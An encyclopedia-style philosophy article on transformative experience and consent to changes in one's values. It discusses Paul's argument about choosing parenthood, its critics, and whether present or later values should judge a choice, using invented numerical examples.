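# Transformative experience and consent to changes in one's own values

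## Choices that change the person who makes them

Falling in love, going to war, emigrating or becoming seriously ill can change what a person cares about. Since the philosopher L. A. Paul published a book about such experiences in 2014, philosophers have called an experience transformative when it teaches a person something that only the experience could teach and also changes their priorities. Many of these experiences happen to people by no choice of their own, but people choose others. The choice that philosophers discuss most is whether to have a child.

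Paul's *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) describes how people ordinarily decide whether to have a child. A childless couple whose health and finances would allow them to have a child talk it over. Each tries to picture life with a child and life without one, and compares the two before they decide. Guides for prospective parents recommend much the same exercise, with questions about where the reader hopes to be in ten years and whether she wants to keep her present career plans.

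Having a child may change what a person values. A woman who puts her work first today may put the child first a year after the birth, and may think her old ranking shallow. Or she may not change at all. If she does, her choice can be judged by her old values or her new ones, and the two judgments may differ.

### Preferences, credences and expected utility

Philosophers usually state the difficulty in the terms of decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. A preference is a person's ranking of one option or outcome above another at a given time. Values are the deep and lasting preferences by which a person judges how to live, which may include devotion to their work but not a liking for tea over coffee. A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow expects a dry day but would not be astonished if it rained. A utility function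 assigns each outcome a number that represents how strongly a person prefers it at a given time.

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(option) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Here each u is the utility of one outcome, and each p is the probability of that outcome if the person takes the option. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, breaks the procedure into four steps. The person assigns a value to every outcome of one option, judges how probable each outcome is, multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results, then repeats this for the other options and chooses the one with the highest total. Nobody does this precisely before having a baby, and Paul claims only that careful people try to approximate it.

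In an invented example, a woman thinks parenthood has a 0.7 probability of going well, which she gives a utility of 80, and a 0.3 probability of going badly, which she gives 10. The expected utility of parenthood is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59. She thinks a childless life has a 0.8 probability of being contented (utility 75) and a 0.2 probability of being lonely (utility 25), so its expected utility is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 25 = 65. She should therefore stay childless, since that has a slightly higher expected utility.

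Now suppose that having a child would change her utility function. As a mother, she would give 95 to parenthood that goes well, 50 to parenthood that goes badly, 40 to the contented childless life and 10 to the lonely one. With the same probabilities, the expected utility is now 81.5 for parenthood and 34 for childlessness. Her ranking has reversed, although she has no new information about how likely each outcome was.

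Her present standard is the set of values she holds when she chooses, and her later standard is the set she holds after the choice has had its effect. She ought to stay childless by her present standard, but to have the child by the later standard of the mother she would become. The fact that 81.5 is larger than 65 doesn't settle the matter, because the two numbers come from different utility functions and nothing so far puts them on a common scale. A post on the OUPblog, Oxford University Press's site, raises the same problem of whose values should count for a person thinking of adoption: those he has when he begins the process, those of his possible future selves, or some compromise between them.

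### Two kinds of transformation

An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person what it is like to have it, which she could not have learned any other way. Crockett (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Transformative Experience*, illustrates this with one of Paul's examples, the durian fruit. A person's friends may tell her that durian smells like dead rats, or that people either love it or despise it. She can believe all of this and still not know what it tastes like or whether she would love it or despise it. She learns both by tasting it, and her life then goes on as before.

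A personally transformative experience substantially changes a person's point of view or her core preferences, meaning what she wants in the part of her life that matters most to her.

Paul's most vivid case combines the two. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula arrives at midnight and offers a woman a single chance to become a vampire, immediately and forever. She has toured castles in Romania and questioned the residents, who all recommend the life. A trusted friend who has already accepted assures her that she will be very happy, but the friend also says that only a vampire can understand the value of being one. So she does not know what the life is like, and she has a reason to discount the testimony, since the bite may have altered what the witnesses want. In an earlier version, in *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) had the vampires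 drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. This detail removes the most obvious moral objection without resolving the puzzle.

Paul thinks parenthood is a real case with this structure. She argues that before having a first child, a person has never felt the attachment, exhaustion and physical upheaval of producing and caring for her own child, and cannot learn what they are like from other people's children. For most people, the experience then changes what they care about. Paul grants that some people do not change in this way, but that is little help to a prospective parent, who cannot tell in advance whether she will be one of them.

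In her strict usage, Paul calls an experience "transformative" only if it is both epistemically and personally transformative, and in her account the new knowledge helps to produce the new preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* allows that the personal change might instead merely arise alongside the epistemic one. Crockett lists which change comes first among the questions that experiments have yet to answer.

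An experience can teach someone what something is like without changing her values, as tasting durian does. An experience might also change her values without teaching her what anything is like. Paul comes close to an example when she jokes that tasting Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, is rarely personally transformative unless the taster is an Australian who has been away from home for a long time. A newcomer must taste Vegemite to know what it is like, but this Australian already knows. If the taste moves her to give up her job abroad and go home, it has changed her without teaching her a new flavour.

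Philosophy Talk's *Why Not Change Your Core Self?* (2019) describes a more drastic case, in which a snap of the fingers replaces all of a person's tastes overnight. Tastes in food and clothing are not values, but it is easy to imagine a snap that turns a socialist into a conservative. The example is flawed, though, because the snap is hardly an experience. There is also a general worry about looking for examples of this kind. Paul describes a personal transformation as one that changes what it is like to be the person. If so, anyone who acquires new values learns what it is like to have them, and every personal transformation would also be an epistemic one.

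A better example is therefore someone who returns to values she once held. Cardiff University's blog post *Choosing for changing selves I* cites work by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join. For a first-time emigrant, this is probably a transformation of both kinds. The case is different for a woman who grew up in a devout village, lost her faith in the city, and moves back after thirty years, knowing that living there will draw her into believing again. She remembers what village life and belief are like, so she may have very little to discover. Yet her present and later standards conflict as sharply as any new parent's.

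The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) reports an argument by the philosopher Briggs that personally transformative experiences cause trouble for decision theory only because preferences shift, and that preferences can shift without any transformative experience. The invented figures above partly support Briggs. The woman had a number for every outcome under both utility functions, but that didn't settle which function she should use. Not knowing what an experience is like is a separate difficulty, and parenthood involves both.

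### Where the ideas came from

Paul takes the epistemic half of the account from the philosophy of mind. In *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986), Frank Jackson imagines Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned everything there is to know about the physical nature of the world from black-and-white books and television. Jackson argues that when she leaves and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red, and he concludes that the physical facts are not all the facts. David Lewis disputes this conclusion in *What Experience Teaches* (1988), arguing that Mary gains the ability to remember, imagine and recognise the experience of red but learns no new fact.

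Paul needs only the premise the two men share, that Mary cannot know what red is like while she is still in the room. From this she infers that Mary also cannot know whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly, and so has no basis for putting a value on leaving. The "cannot" is practical. In a postscript to *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, Lewis says that a person will never know the taste of Vegemite without tasting it, unless the experience, or counterfeit traces of it, somehow came about in them by other means, which ordinary choosers do not have.

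Edna Ullmann-Margalit anticipated the personal half of this idea. She thought that decision theory holds for medium-sized decisions, much as Newtonian physics holds for medium-sized objects. Her mid-1980s essay *Opting* distinguishes big decisions by four features, and she returned to the theme in *Big Decisions* (2006). First, a big decision is likely to transform the core of the person, meaning her beliefs and utilities, and to do so abruptly. Second, it is irrevocable, because reversing it would be impossible or ruinous, and she would in any case no longer be the same person. Third, she makes it knowingly, believing that she has a genuine choice and that it will change her permanently. Fourth, the option she rejects stays with her as a kind of shadow, and she measures the life she chose against it. Edward VIII's abdication is one of Ullmann-Margalit's tentative examples.

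Ullmann-Margalit calls such choices "opting" and distinguishes them from converting and drifting. A person who converts knows that her life is about to change but sees no real alternative. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy was a convert in this sense when he went to live among the peasants. A person who drifts makes a series of small decisions and realizes only in hindsight that they added up to a large one. Ullmann-Margalit's definition also excludes changes that come from outside, such as an accident or conscription. This boundary is reasonable for a theory of decision, but it leaves out people whose values someone else has changed, or whose values have changed too slowly for them to notice.

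Ullmann-Margalit's puzzle is that we judge whether a choice is rational by the chooser's beliefs and desires, but opting replaces those beliefs and desires with others. A note in the 2006 paper illustrates this with a story in which what the future will be like is no mystery. A man put off having children because his friends had all become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit responds to the question of whether he chose rightly by asking who is answering, and on whose behalf. Villiger credits Paul with connecting this sort of change to the sort that Mary undergoes, and with claiming that the two together create a decision puzzle of their own.

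Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically. The document can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. By middle age his ideals have faded, and he asks her to revoke the document.

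Derek Parfit distinguishes the Russian's request from a smoker's request that a friend refuse him cigarettes, and from Odysseus's order to be kept tied to the mast. In those cases others may ignore the later plea because addiction or temptation clouds the man's judgement. The Russian's judgement may be clear, since he has simply stopped being a socialist, and most people think that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him. Parfit suggests that the wife can still refuse if she regards the man now asking as a later self of the man she promised. He thinks this can be more than a figure of speech, because on his view a person's identity over time consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which can weaken.

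Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the argument proves too much. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young one had no right to give away his land, since on Parfit's own account one self cannot bind another. The wife has presumably changed in twenty years too, and may no longer be bound. And a man who loses his socialism keeps most of his memories and much of his character, so he should keep some of his power to release her from the promise. These are good objections to dividing the husband into two promise-holders, but the wife still has two sincere and competent requests from one husband and can honour only one. Beck quotes the version of the story that Parfit published in 1984, in which the young man calls the future husband his "corrupted" later self. The young man is judging the older one by his own ideals, and the older man would perhaps say that he had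 grown up.

### Three separate questions

Paul argues that a person cannot rationally choose such a change, at least not by picturing how each outcome would be for them, as people ordinarily try to do.

Another question is whether a person can validly consent to being changed. Valid consent is permission that is informed, understood, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to give it. It doesn't require a rational choice, since people can validly consent to unwise things. Consent becomes a pressing question when someone else will carry out the change, as Dracula would in turning a person into a vampire.

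Another question is whose standards determine when one party may change someone else's values or prevent them from changing. The Russian's wife faces this question when she decides whether to sign. So does a company whose recommender system, the software that selects what each user sees next, alters what its users want. The wife has explicit instructions from her husband, though they conflict. The users may have given none, and if their preferences change gradually, they are drifting in Ullmann-Margalit's sense and never face a decision where they could say which of their values should govern it.

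## Paul's argument that such choices cannot be made rationally

Paul argues that the couple who picture life with and without a child can't improve their picture of life with a child by taking more care, because they have no experience to base it on until they have one.

The couple are comparing what Paul calls subjective value, the value to a person of living through an outcome, which depends on what it is like for them. This is broader than pleasure. The philosopher Krister Bykvist points out in a 2015 review of Paul's book that she counts what it is like to have beliefs, emotions and desires as well as sensations. A night spent beside a sick baby might have high subjective value for a parent who got no pleasure from it.

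Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person chooses whether to have a child by comparing the subjective values of the outcomes.
2. To choose rationally in this way, she must have good grounds for giving each outcome at least a rough subjective value.
3. She has such grounds only if she knows what the outcome would be like for her.
4. Having a first child is epistemically transformative, so she cannot know what it would be like until she has had one.
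5. Therefore she cannot work out the expected value of having a child, and cannot rationally choose in this way either to have one or to remain childless.

Paul's conclusion applies equally to someone who stays childless because she is sure she would hate being a parent. Paul would also say that the hypothetical woman described earlier, who gave a utility of 80 to parenthood that goes well and 10 to parenthood that goes badly, had no basis for either number. Paul thinks that even if the 80 turned out to be right, she would not have assigned it rationally, because she was guessing.

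Decision theorists have rules for people who cannot assign probabilities to outcomes. Under maximin, a person takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and under maximax, the option whose best outcome is best. Paul replies that a person must still assign values to the outcomes to use either rule. A cautious diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can choose the plain steak over the odd-sounding seafood because she has eaten good and bad seafood before. But a visitor to Australia who has tasted nothing like Vegemite cannot apply either rule to it, since she doesn't know how bad or how good the experience could be.

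### Where the argument does not apply

In *Transformative Choice* (2015), Paul says that a person cannot rationally decide to become a parent, at least if the decision depends on what she thinks parenthood would be like for her. This conclusion does not apply to someone who has a child because the family needs an heir or more workers on the farm. Bykvist gives further examples of choices that Paul accepts as possibly rational: refusing to become a vampire because it is deeply immoral, refusing to fight because the war is unjust, and becoming a doctor to cure the illness that killed one's sister. *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017) likewise treats the conclusion as conditional on what Paul regards as our culture's paradigm of rational decision-making.

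Other grounds don't always make a choice rational. Paul imagines someone who wants a child in order to pass on her DNA. A bad enough experience of parenthood would outweigh the satisfaction of that desire, so she still needs some idea of how bad it could be. By contrast, a large cash prize for tasting Vegemite would outweigh even the worst taste it could plausibly have. A non-experiential reason therefore settles a choice only when it outweighs anything the experience could plausibly be like. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul says that she never meant to put objective values aside, and that they rarely single out one option in intensely personal choices. This seems right about most decisions on whether to have a child, since morality usually permits either answer.

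How much people really care about subjective value is partly an empirical question. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* criticises existing experiments on this, especially a 2018 one by Reuter and Messerli, for overlooking evaluability bias, the tendency in everyday deliberation to give less weight to a consideration that is hard to assess. If this bias affects the experiments, a participant could give little weight to what parenthood would be like and still care about it a great deal.

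### Predicting whether one will like it

Most critics attack the claim that a person who doesn't know what an experience is like has no grounds for valuing it. Bykvist first argues that the notion of subjective value is unclear. Paul says that it depends on what a person cares about, but also that the sheer intensity of an experience contributes to it. If intensity counted by itself, a fruit's extreme bitterness could make tasting it good for someone disgusted by the bitterness. Bykvist finds it more plausible that subjective value depends on the person's responses, so that an experience has it for her if and only if she cares about some feature of what the experience is like. To value the experience, she then needs only to predict whether, and how much, she will like it. She can do this without knowing what it is like, as long as she has reasonable credences about her own future responses.

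Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, make the same point with an example they call the Mystery Closet. Jackson's Mary, still in her black-and-white room, reads about a funfair attraction that gives people an extremely rare experience. Thousands of customers have tried it, all say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what the experience is like, but she can still rationally expect to value it, and she should go in if she gets the chance. The same holds for bad experiences. Someone who has never been tortured can rationally refuse to be tortured for a few dollars.

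Mixed reports are harder to use but still usable. Dougherty and colleagues imagine that half of those who try durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating. Suppose Mary assigns a utility of 6 to liking it, −4 to finding it nauseating, and 0 to not tasting it (these numbers are invented). With a credence of 0.5 in each reaction, the expected utility of tasting is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1, so she has a small reason to try it.

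Paul would ask where the 6 and the −4 came from. When Elizabeth Harman suggested to her that one could list "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as outcomes, Paul answered that one would need to know how intense the delight or disgust was, and that one can learn this only from experience. But people often report intensity, as when they call something "slightly nauseating". Behaviour is also evidence of intensity. Dougherty and colleagues describe a dog bounding along a beach with its tail wagging, which anyone can see is having a very good time, although nobody knows what it is like to be a dog. Similarly, if someone crosses a city every week to buy durian, Mary can get some idea of how much a person can like it. This evidence doesn't give a precise figure, but Paul asks only for a rough one.

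Paul has conceded much of this. Dougherty and colleagues report that she agreed, in correspondence, that Mary can rationally rely on testimony in both the closet case and the simple durian case. Her remaining worry was that people vary widely in how they value many transformative experiences. In her 2019 replies, Paul goes further and says that a person can learn the value of an experience from expert advice, though not what the experience is like. A man blind from birth may be right to believe someone who tells him that green will be his favourite colour, but he will not know what green looks like.

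Paul also argues that knowing what an experience is like matters because life-changing choices involve sacrifices. The blind man may find his way around less well after an operation, because he has spent a lifetime developing skills that do not rely on sight, and his relationships with his wife and children will change. A woman with a thriving career may earn less and advance more slowly if she has a child. Paul says that knowing what the chosen life is like helps people understand why such sacrifices are worth making. She adds that a mother's love for her child changes how she experiences everything she gives up, so a woman cannot foresee how she will respond to these losses until she has the child.

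These are good reasons for wanting to know what parenthood is like, but they don't show that choosing without this knowledge is irrational. Other parents who gave up careers and came to love their children can say whether the loss still hurts. Their answers are evidence about how a new mother will respond, even if they can't convey what that love feels like.

### Similar experiences and better imaginations

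Other critics argue that prospective parents know more about what parenthood is like than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Harman's argument that someone who has brought up a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has evidence of what parenthood is like. Krishnamurthy adds babysitting and raising a cat as sources of evidence. Sharadin (2015) argues that people can form reasonable expectations about what being a parent will be like, and that these are enough to make the ordinary way of deciding rational. He points to facts of parenthood such as being short of sleep and money, which graduate students in philosophy have already experienced.

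Paul thinks that looking after other people's children cannot teach someone what being a parent is like, and points out that babysitters do not undergo the hormonal changes that new mothers and fathers do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Paul replies to Harman's example that if a sibling's experience was close enough to parenthood, that person has already been transformed, and having a child would not be transformative for them. This reply saves the claim that nobody can know in advance what a transformative experience is like, but only by making it true by definition. It also leaves open how many prospective parents face a transformative choice.

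A person also doesn't need complete knowledge of an experience to estimate its value roughly. Dougherty and colleagues observe that someone who has hated soy sauce, parmesan and anchovies has reason to expect to dislike Vegemite once she hears that it is very salty and savoury. A kindergarten teacher who delights in children and doesn't mind the mess has some reason to expect to enjoy parenthood. Bykvist reports that Paul herself, in the Afterword to her book, allows that only some features of what an experience is like may matter to its value, and that a person may have experienced those features before. Someone who has gone without sleep and been devoted to a vulnerable person might know enough to estimate the value of parenthood roughly.

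Zimmerman and Ullman (2020) built a computer model of this kind of reasoning. In their example, a man at a market stall finds a yellow, grape-shaped thing and wonders whether to eat it. The model represents each food by its shape, its colour and five basic tastes (sweet, sour, salty, bitter and umami), and arranges foods in a hierarchy, with particular grapes under grapes and grapes under fruit. Foods in the same group tend to share a shape and a taste, but their colours vary more. They gave the model past experience of green grapes and green broccoli, then presented the yellow object. The model placed it with the grapes, predicted that it would taste like a green grape, and assigned it about the same expected utility as one.

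The model shows how a person could reach a justified estimate of something new from very few examples. But it works because the new thing belongs to a familiar group, and Paul would say that parenthood does not belong to one. The model can create new groups, but its predictions of how the new thing will taste are then based on less evidence.

Other critics attribute the difficulty to limits in how people use their imagination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Amy Kind thinks that imagining a transformative experience differs only in degree from imagining an ordinary one. Someone with a good enough imagination could imagine parenthood by scaling up from babysitting, perhaps with the help of novels and films. Nomy Arpaly thinks that people often fail to imagine an experience because a telling detail has not occurred to them. For example, if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be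 cold before it reached the stomach, which is obvious once someone mentions it. People can also be too confident in their imaginations to believe what others tell them. Arpaly's example is a family who do not believe a relative's account of being depressed.

Paul accepts that people can train their imaginations, but doubts that this achieves much. She says a film about Vietnam does not teach anyone what it was like to fight there, and suggests that anyone who disagrees try telling a veteran so. She seems right about veterans, and more clearly right about gaining a new sense, such as sight. No amount of detail would let a blind man imagine how green looks, as it lets a reader imagine the temperature of the giraffe's coffee. But Arpaly's family went wrong by trusting their imagination over testimony, and Paul agrees that people should give more credence to the testimony of those whose lives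 they cannot imagine. This advice would make little sense unless testimony could support a judgement about how good or bad an experience is.

### When the reports conflict

After conceding the mystery box, Paul still worried that parents disagree. Sarah Moss has developed this worry into a defence of Paul, and the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates her argument with childbirth. Suppose that half of the women who give birth call the experience miraculous. A pregnant woman might conclude that she has a 50% chance of finding it miraculous. But suppose also that only 10% of women who decline an epidural call it miraculous. A woman who plans to decline one cannot use the 50% figure, and a woman who is undecided doesn't know that the figure applies to her. Moss calls the smaller group an alternative reference class. A person who cannot rule out belonging to such a class doesn't know the probability,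 and prospective parents may not know which of their traits put them in one.

Moss's argument about knowledge is convincing, but calculating expected utility requires only reasonable credences. Suppose that 60% of women who have an epidural call the birth miraculous, compared with 10% of those who don't, and that a woman thinks she has a 50% chance of having one. Her credence that she will find the birth miraculous should be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. The case is harder if she suspects that some trait of hers matters but has no idea which, because any single number would then be falsely precise.

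But the same problem arises in cases that involve no transformative experience. Dougherty and colleagues borrow an example from Adam Elga in which a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is very unclear how confident one should be that the next object will be toothpaste, even though everyone knows what toothpaste is like. Some philosophers respond that a person in this position should have a range of credences instead of a precise one, and a prospective parent could do the same. If having a child came out better across her whole range, she could still choose it rationally. If it came out better at one end and worse at the other, her evidence would not settle the choice.

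Dougherty and colleagues suspect that Paul's examples are persuasive partly because they confuse two kinds of ignorance: not knowing what an experience is like, and not knowing which of several experiences one will have. Paul imagines a new vampire who finds that chicken blood disgusts her and that she craves human blood. Before the bite, she doesn't know whether she will be disgusted or delighted, which is the kind of uncertainty decision theory is designed to handle.

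They also object that the original argument covers too much. On that argument, Mary would need a utility for parenthood before she could rationally accept a first date, because there is some small chance that the date will lead to her becoming a parent. Paul has since narrowed her interest to high-stakes choices. This is a reasonable view of which cases matter, but stakes play no part in the premises. If not knowing what an experience is like makes it impossible to estimate its utility even roughly, the same is true of tasting durian for the first time.

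### Sally and authenticity

A prospective parent might set her imagination aside and consult surveys of how satisfied parents are. Paul thinks this would require giving up too much. The studies she cites, all from 2013 or earlier, had mixed results. Many found that parents with children at home were on average less satisfied with their lives than people without children, while people who had never had children were about as satisfied as parents whose children had left home. One study found higher life satisfaction among fathers but not among mothers. If the balance of this evidence is right, someone who follows it should stay childless.

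Paul then imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one only because she knows this will maximize her utility. Paul finds this bizarre, since Sally's own preferences about what her life is like seem to play no part in the decision. Paul finds it equally bizarre that Anne, who has always expected a child to make her miserable, would have one if the statistics favored it. In her book, as Bykvist quotes it, Paul describes Sally as "giving up autonomy for the sake of rationality".

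Bykvist replies that there are two ways to imagine Sally. One Sally wants a child because she thinks it will make her happy. When she learns that it probably won't, she changes her plan, as someone might cancel a beach holiday after seeing the forecast. The other Sally has no view of her own and stays childless because a social scientist told her to. She has handed over control of her life, but most people who read surveys don't do that. Paul's description fits the first Sally much better. One could add a third Sally, who wants a child for its own sake and doesn't much mind whether it makes her happy. It would be odd for her to give way to a survey of life satisfaction, because the survey doesn't measure what she wants.

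Dougherty and colleagues explain why the case might still seem troubling. Deliberation can be first-personal because a person imagines living through the outcomes, or because she aims to satisfy her own desires. Authenticity plausibly requires her to aim at satisfying her own desires, but it doesn't obviously require her to imagine the outcomes. Nobody would call it inauthentic to enter the Mystery Closet because thousands of people had loved it.

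Sally has better reasons to hesitate. A survey compares people who had children with people who did not, and these groups may have differed all along, so the average difference between them may not be the difference a child would make to her. Paul also says that no existing evidence is detailed enough for an individual to work out which parents she would resemble. Better studies might answer both of these statistical objections. But Paul suspects that more evidence would be of limited help, because a person would need to know things about herself that she could learn only from the experience.

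Her later defence of authenticity rests on a different argument. Paul supposes that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy is happy and content. This would be a poor reason to have one, because the operation produces the contentment. The same doubt applies to the vampires' enthusiasm for their own life. If an experience makes people approve of it, their approval isn't independent evidence that it was right for the person they used to be.

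This is a much stronger argument than the one about Sally, but it has little to do with not knowing what the experience is like. Someone who had been temporarily lobotomised, and remembered it perfectly, could refuse the permanent operation for the same reason. It also doesn't justify Sally in ignoring her evidence. Parents in the surveys she read reported being less satisfied, and if parenthood makes people view it more favourably, their dissatisfaction should worry her even more.

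### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution to the problem of transformative choices is to change what the choice is about. A woman who wonders whether to have a child cannot say how good it would be to live as a parent, but she can ask whether she wants to discover what it is like. Paul calls this discovery revelation, and as Bykvist explains the proposal, it has a subjective value of its own whether the experience turns out to be good or bad. The woman can therefore assign it a value now and compare it with the life she already has. If she has the child, she does so to find out who she will become, and if she declines, Paul says, she is choosing to keep her current life and self.

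This has some appeal. It suits someone deciding whether to taste durian, where curiosity is a good enough reason and a bad taste lasts only a minute. It also fits the experience of parents, who often say they had no idea what they were getting into but do not seem to think this made them foolish.

However, many people do not value such discoveries for their own sake. Bykvist says he is one of them, and doubts that this makes him irrational. If Paul replied that people like him should decline such experiences, then an incurious man who longed for a family would have no reason from subjective value to start one, which seems wrong.

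Even a curious person needs some idea of how bad a new experience might be. Torture would teach most people what something is like, but nobody thinks this is a good reason to try it. The obvious explanation is that how bad it would be far outweighs the interest of finding out. Anyone who reasons this way has already assigned a rough value to an experience they have never had. If they can do this for torture, it is hard to see why a prospective parent cannot begin to do it for parenthood. Zimmerman and Ullman's model of novelty is more plausible. In it, a person can add a positive or negative value for newness to the value she expects from the taste, so curiosity counts alongside her other expectations instead of replacing them.

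Revelation also gives little help when both options are transformative. Someone who must choose between becoming a soldier and becoming a doctor will discover a new kind of life either way. Paul recognizes such cases and says the person must choose to discover one life over the other. But the person can't base that choice on which life would be better, since on Paul's account she doesn't know. The problem may be more common than Paul suggests when she contrasts being transformed with keeping one's current self. A childless woman of thirty doesn't know what it is like to be childless at seventy, and she will change over those forty years even if she never has a baby.

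Another difficulty is that these choices affect other people. A child may reasonably hope that its parents had a better reason than curiosity for having it, and a soldier's discovery of what war is like does not benefit the people he shoots. *Choosing to be changed* objects that if revelation is the only basis for a transformative choice, the chooser ignores moral reasons and also her practical identity, roughly the commitments and roles through which she understands who she is. Paul's 2019 replies make clear that she doesn't want people to ignore moral reasons, so revelation must be one consideration among several, and in many cases a minor one. Agnes Callard criticises the appeal to revelation for a different reason. She thinks people can work towards a value they do not yet fully grasp.

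### Ignorance or a change of values

Bykvist concludes that Paul has misdiagnosed the difficulty. He thinks transformative choices cause trouble for rational choice mainly because they change people's deepest values, and much less because people cannot know in exact detail what their new lives would be like. Dougherty and colleagues similarly argue that standard decision theory bases a person's choice on her current preferences, so if her future preferences also matter, she needs a further account of how they matter. They think this problem is real but has nothing to do with epistemic transformation.

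Paul replies that the new knowledge and the change in values cannot be separated in life-defining cases, because what a new parent learns is what changes her values. This may well be how parenthood changes people, but the two can still create separate problems that call for different remedies. Someone who has never tasted durian can rely on testimony, a guess from similar foods and perhaps some curiosity. But testimony about village life would not settle whether the woman returning to the devout village where she grew up should let herself become a believer again.

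Zimmerman and Ullman ran experiments that fit Bykvist's diagnosis, though on a very small scale. They asked people online to imagine two doors, one leading to five minutes of mildly painful electric shocks and the other to five minutes of petting a fluffy puppy. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated the shocks at about −65 and the puppy at about 70. One group of 79 could first press an imaginary button that would make the puppy 20 points more pleasant, and 71% said they would. A different group of 64 could press a button that would make the shocks more pleasant to them than the puppy. Only 48% said they would, although they would have enjoyed themselves more and the effect would have worn off after five minutes.

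Zimmerman and Ullman suggest that people judge the altered future partly by their present preferences, giving them a weight of about a tenth. On the average ratings, the shocks would be worth about 90 to the altered person and −65 to the present one, so their weighted value is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−65) = 74.5. This is only slightly more than the 70 that the puppy offers without the button, which would explain why participants split almost evenly. But part of the reluctance may be a dislike of any tampering, since some people refused even the button that improved the puppy, one of them because it would be "like taking a drug". An imaginary choice about five minutes of pleasure is also very different from a choice about whom to love or what to believe. Still, the second group knew how much they would enjoy the shocks, and about half of them did not want to become people who enjoyed them.

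## Judging a change of values by present or by later standards

A change of values can be hard to judge even with full information. Suppose the woman who left her devout village and lost her faith is deciding whether to move back, and she knows everything relevant about both lives. If she stays in the city, she will keep her current values. If she returns, she will believe again within a few years and judge her life as a believer.

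She now values staying at 10 and returning at 4 (the figures are invented). If she returned, she would come to value staying at 2 and returning at 12.

| Whose values | Staying in the city | Returning to the village |
|---|---|---|
| Hers now | 10 | 4 |
| Hers later, if she stays | 10 | 4 |
| Hers later, if she returns | 2 | 12 |

Nothing in this case is uncertain, so there are no probabilities by which to weight the outcomes. Her present standard favours staying, but her later standard depends on what she does. Whether she stays or returns, she will be glad she did. A rule of doing whatever she will later approve of therefore recommends both options, and a rule of avoiding whatever she will regret forbids neither.

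She can't settle the matter by pointing out that 12 is more than 10, because the two numbers come from different utility functions, as the prospective mother's did. Halving the believer's 2 and 12 to 1 and 6 would represent the same preferences, but the largest number in the table would then be the 10 for staying.

### The case for each standard

The obvious argument for the present standard is that the woman's present values belong to the person choosing. The believer does not exist yet, and if the woman stays in the city, the believer never will, so nobody will exist to complain that the woman ignored the believer's wishes.

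Some philosophers would defend the present standard by appealing to subjectivism, the view that a person's reasons for acting come from her desires. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer discusses Parfit's objection that subjectivism cannot explain why a person's future reasons have authority now. For example, a thirty-year-old who doesn't care what happens to her at seventy still seems to have a reason to save for a pension. Shemmer thinks Parfit is partly right, and that future reasons sometimes have authority in present deliberation. Subjectivists disagree about whether only current desires are fundamental sources of reasons.

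However, the pension example supports the later standard less than it seems to. The saver will want money at seventy whatever she does now (if she lives that long), whereas the woman will have a believer's desires only if she goes back to the village.

The main objection to the present standard is that it can entrench bad values. A man who despises foreigners might refuse a job abroad because he would come to like them, and by his present values he would be right to refuse. The standard allows a change only if the person's existing values favour it, as when an impatient person wishes to be patient. It therefore works well only for people whose values were fairly good to begin with.

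One advantage of the later standard is that it belongs to the person who lives with the outcome. If the woman returns at fifty, she may spend thirty years as a believer. It would be strange to call those years bad for her just because she would have disliked the idea at forty-nine.

The chapter *How should we treat our future selves?* goes further and treats prudence as a moral duty. It argues that a person must preserve her future agency, and that her future self has a claim to pursue her own principles of action. The young Russian who arranged to give away his estates before he inherited them seems to violate that claim, because the middle-aged man has different principles and can no longer act on them. The duty doesn't help much in the village case, because the woman could live by her principles whether she stayed or returned. The duty applies to whichever future self comes to exist, and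 she is asking which one to bring about. It would count against a change that left her unable to act on any principles, as a lobotomy might.

The later standard relies on retrospective endorsement, which is a person's approval of a change she has already undergone. The objection is that the change itself produces the approval, as in Paul's lobotomy example. In the 2014 version of her vampire story, Paul imagines that all of the chooser's friends and family have already become vampires and tell her that it is the best thing ever. Their enthusiasm is a reason to accept the bite only if vampires are good judges of which life is better. But accepting them as good judges means trusting the values the bite gave them, and the chooser doesn't yet know whether those values are worth having.

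The same circularity affects the woman who stays in the city. She approves of having stayed because she has kept the values that led her to stay, and those values came partly from thirty years of living among unbelievers. Her approval is no more independent than the believer's. This circularity is a good reason not to let later approval decide between the two lives, but it doesn't show that the present standard is correct.

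### When being glad later is a good reason

People often rely on later approval, though, and much of the time they seem right to. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with an evening when she could either work on a paper or go to a film. In what seems to be good reasoning, she realises that if she works, she will be glad of it the next day, and concludes that she should work.

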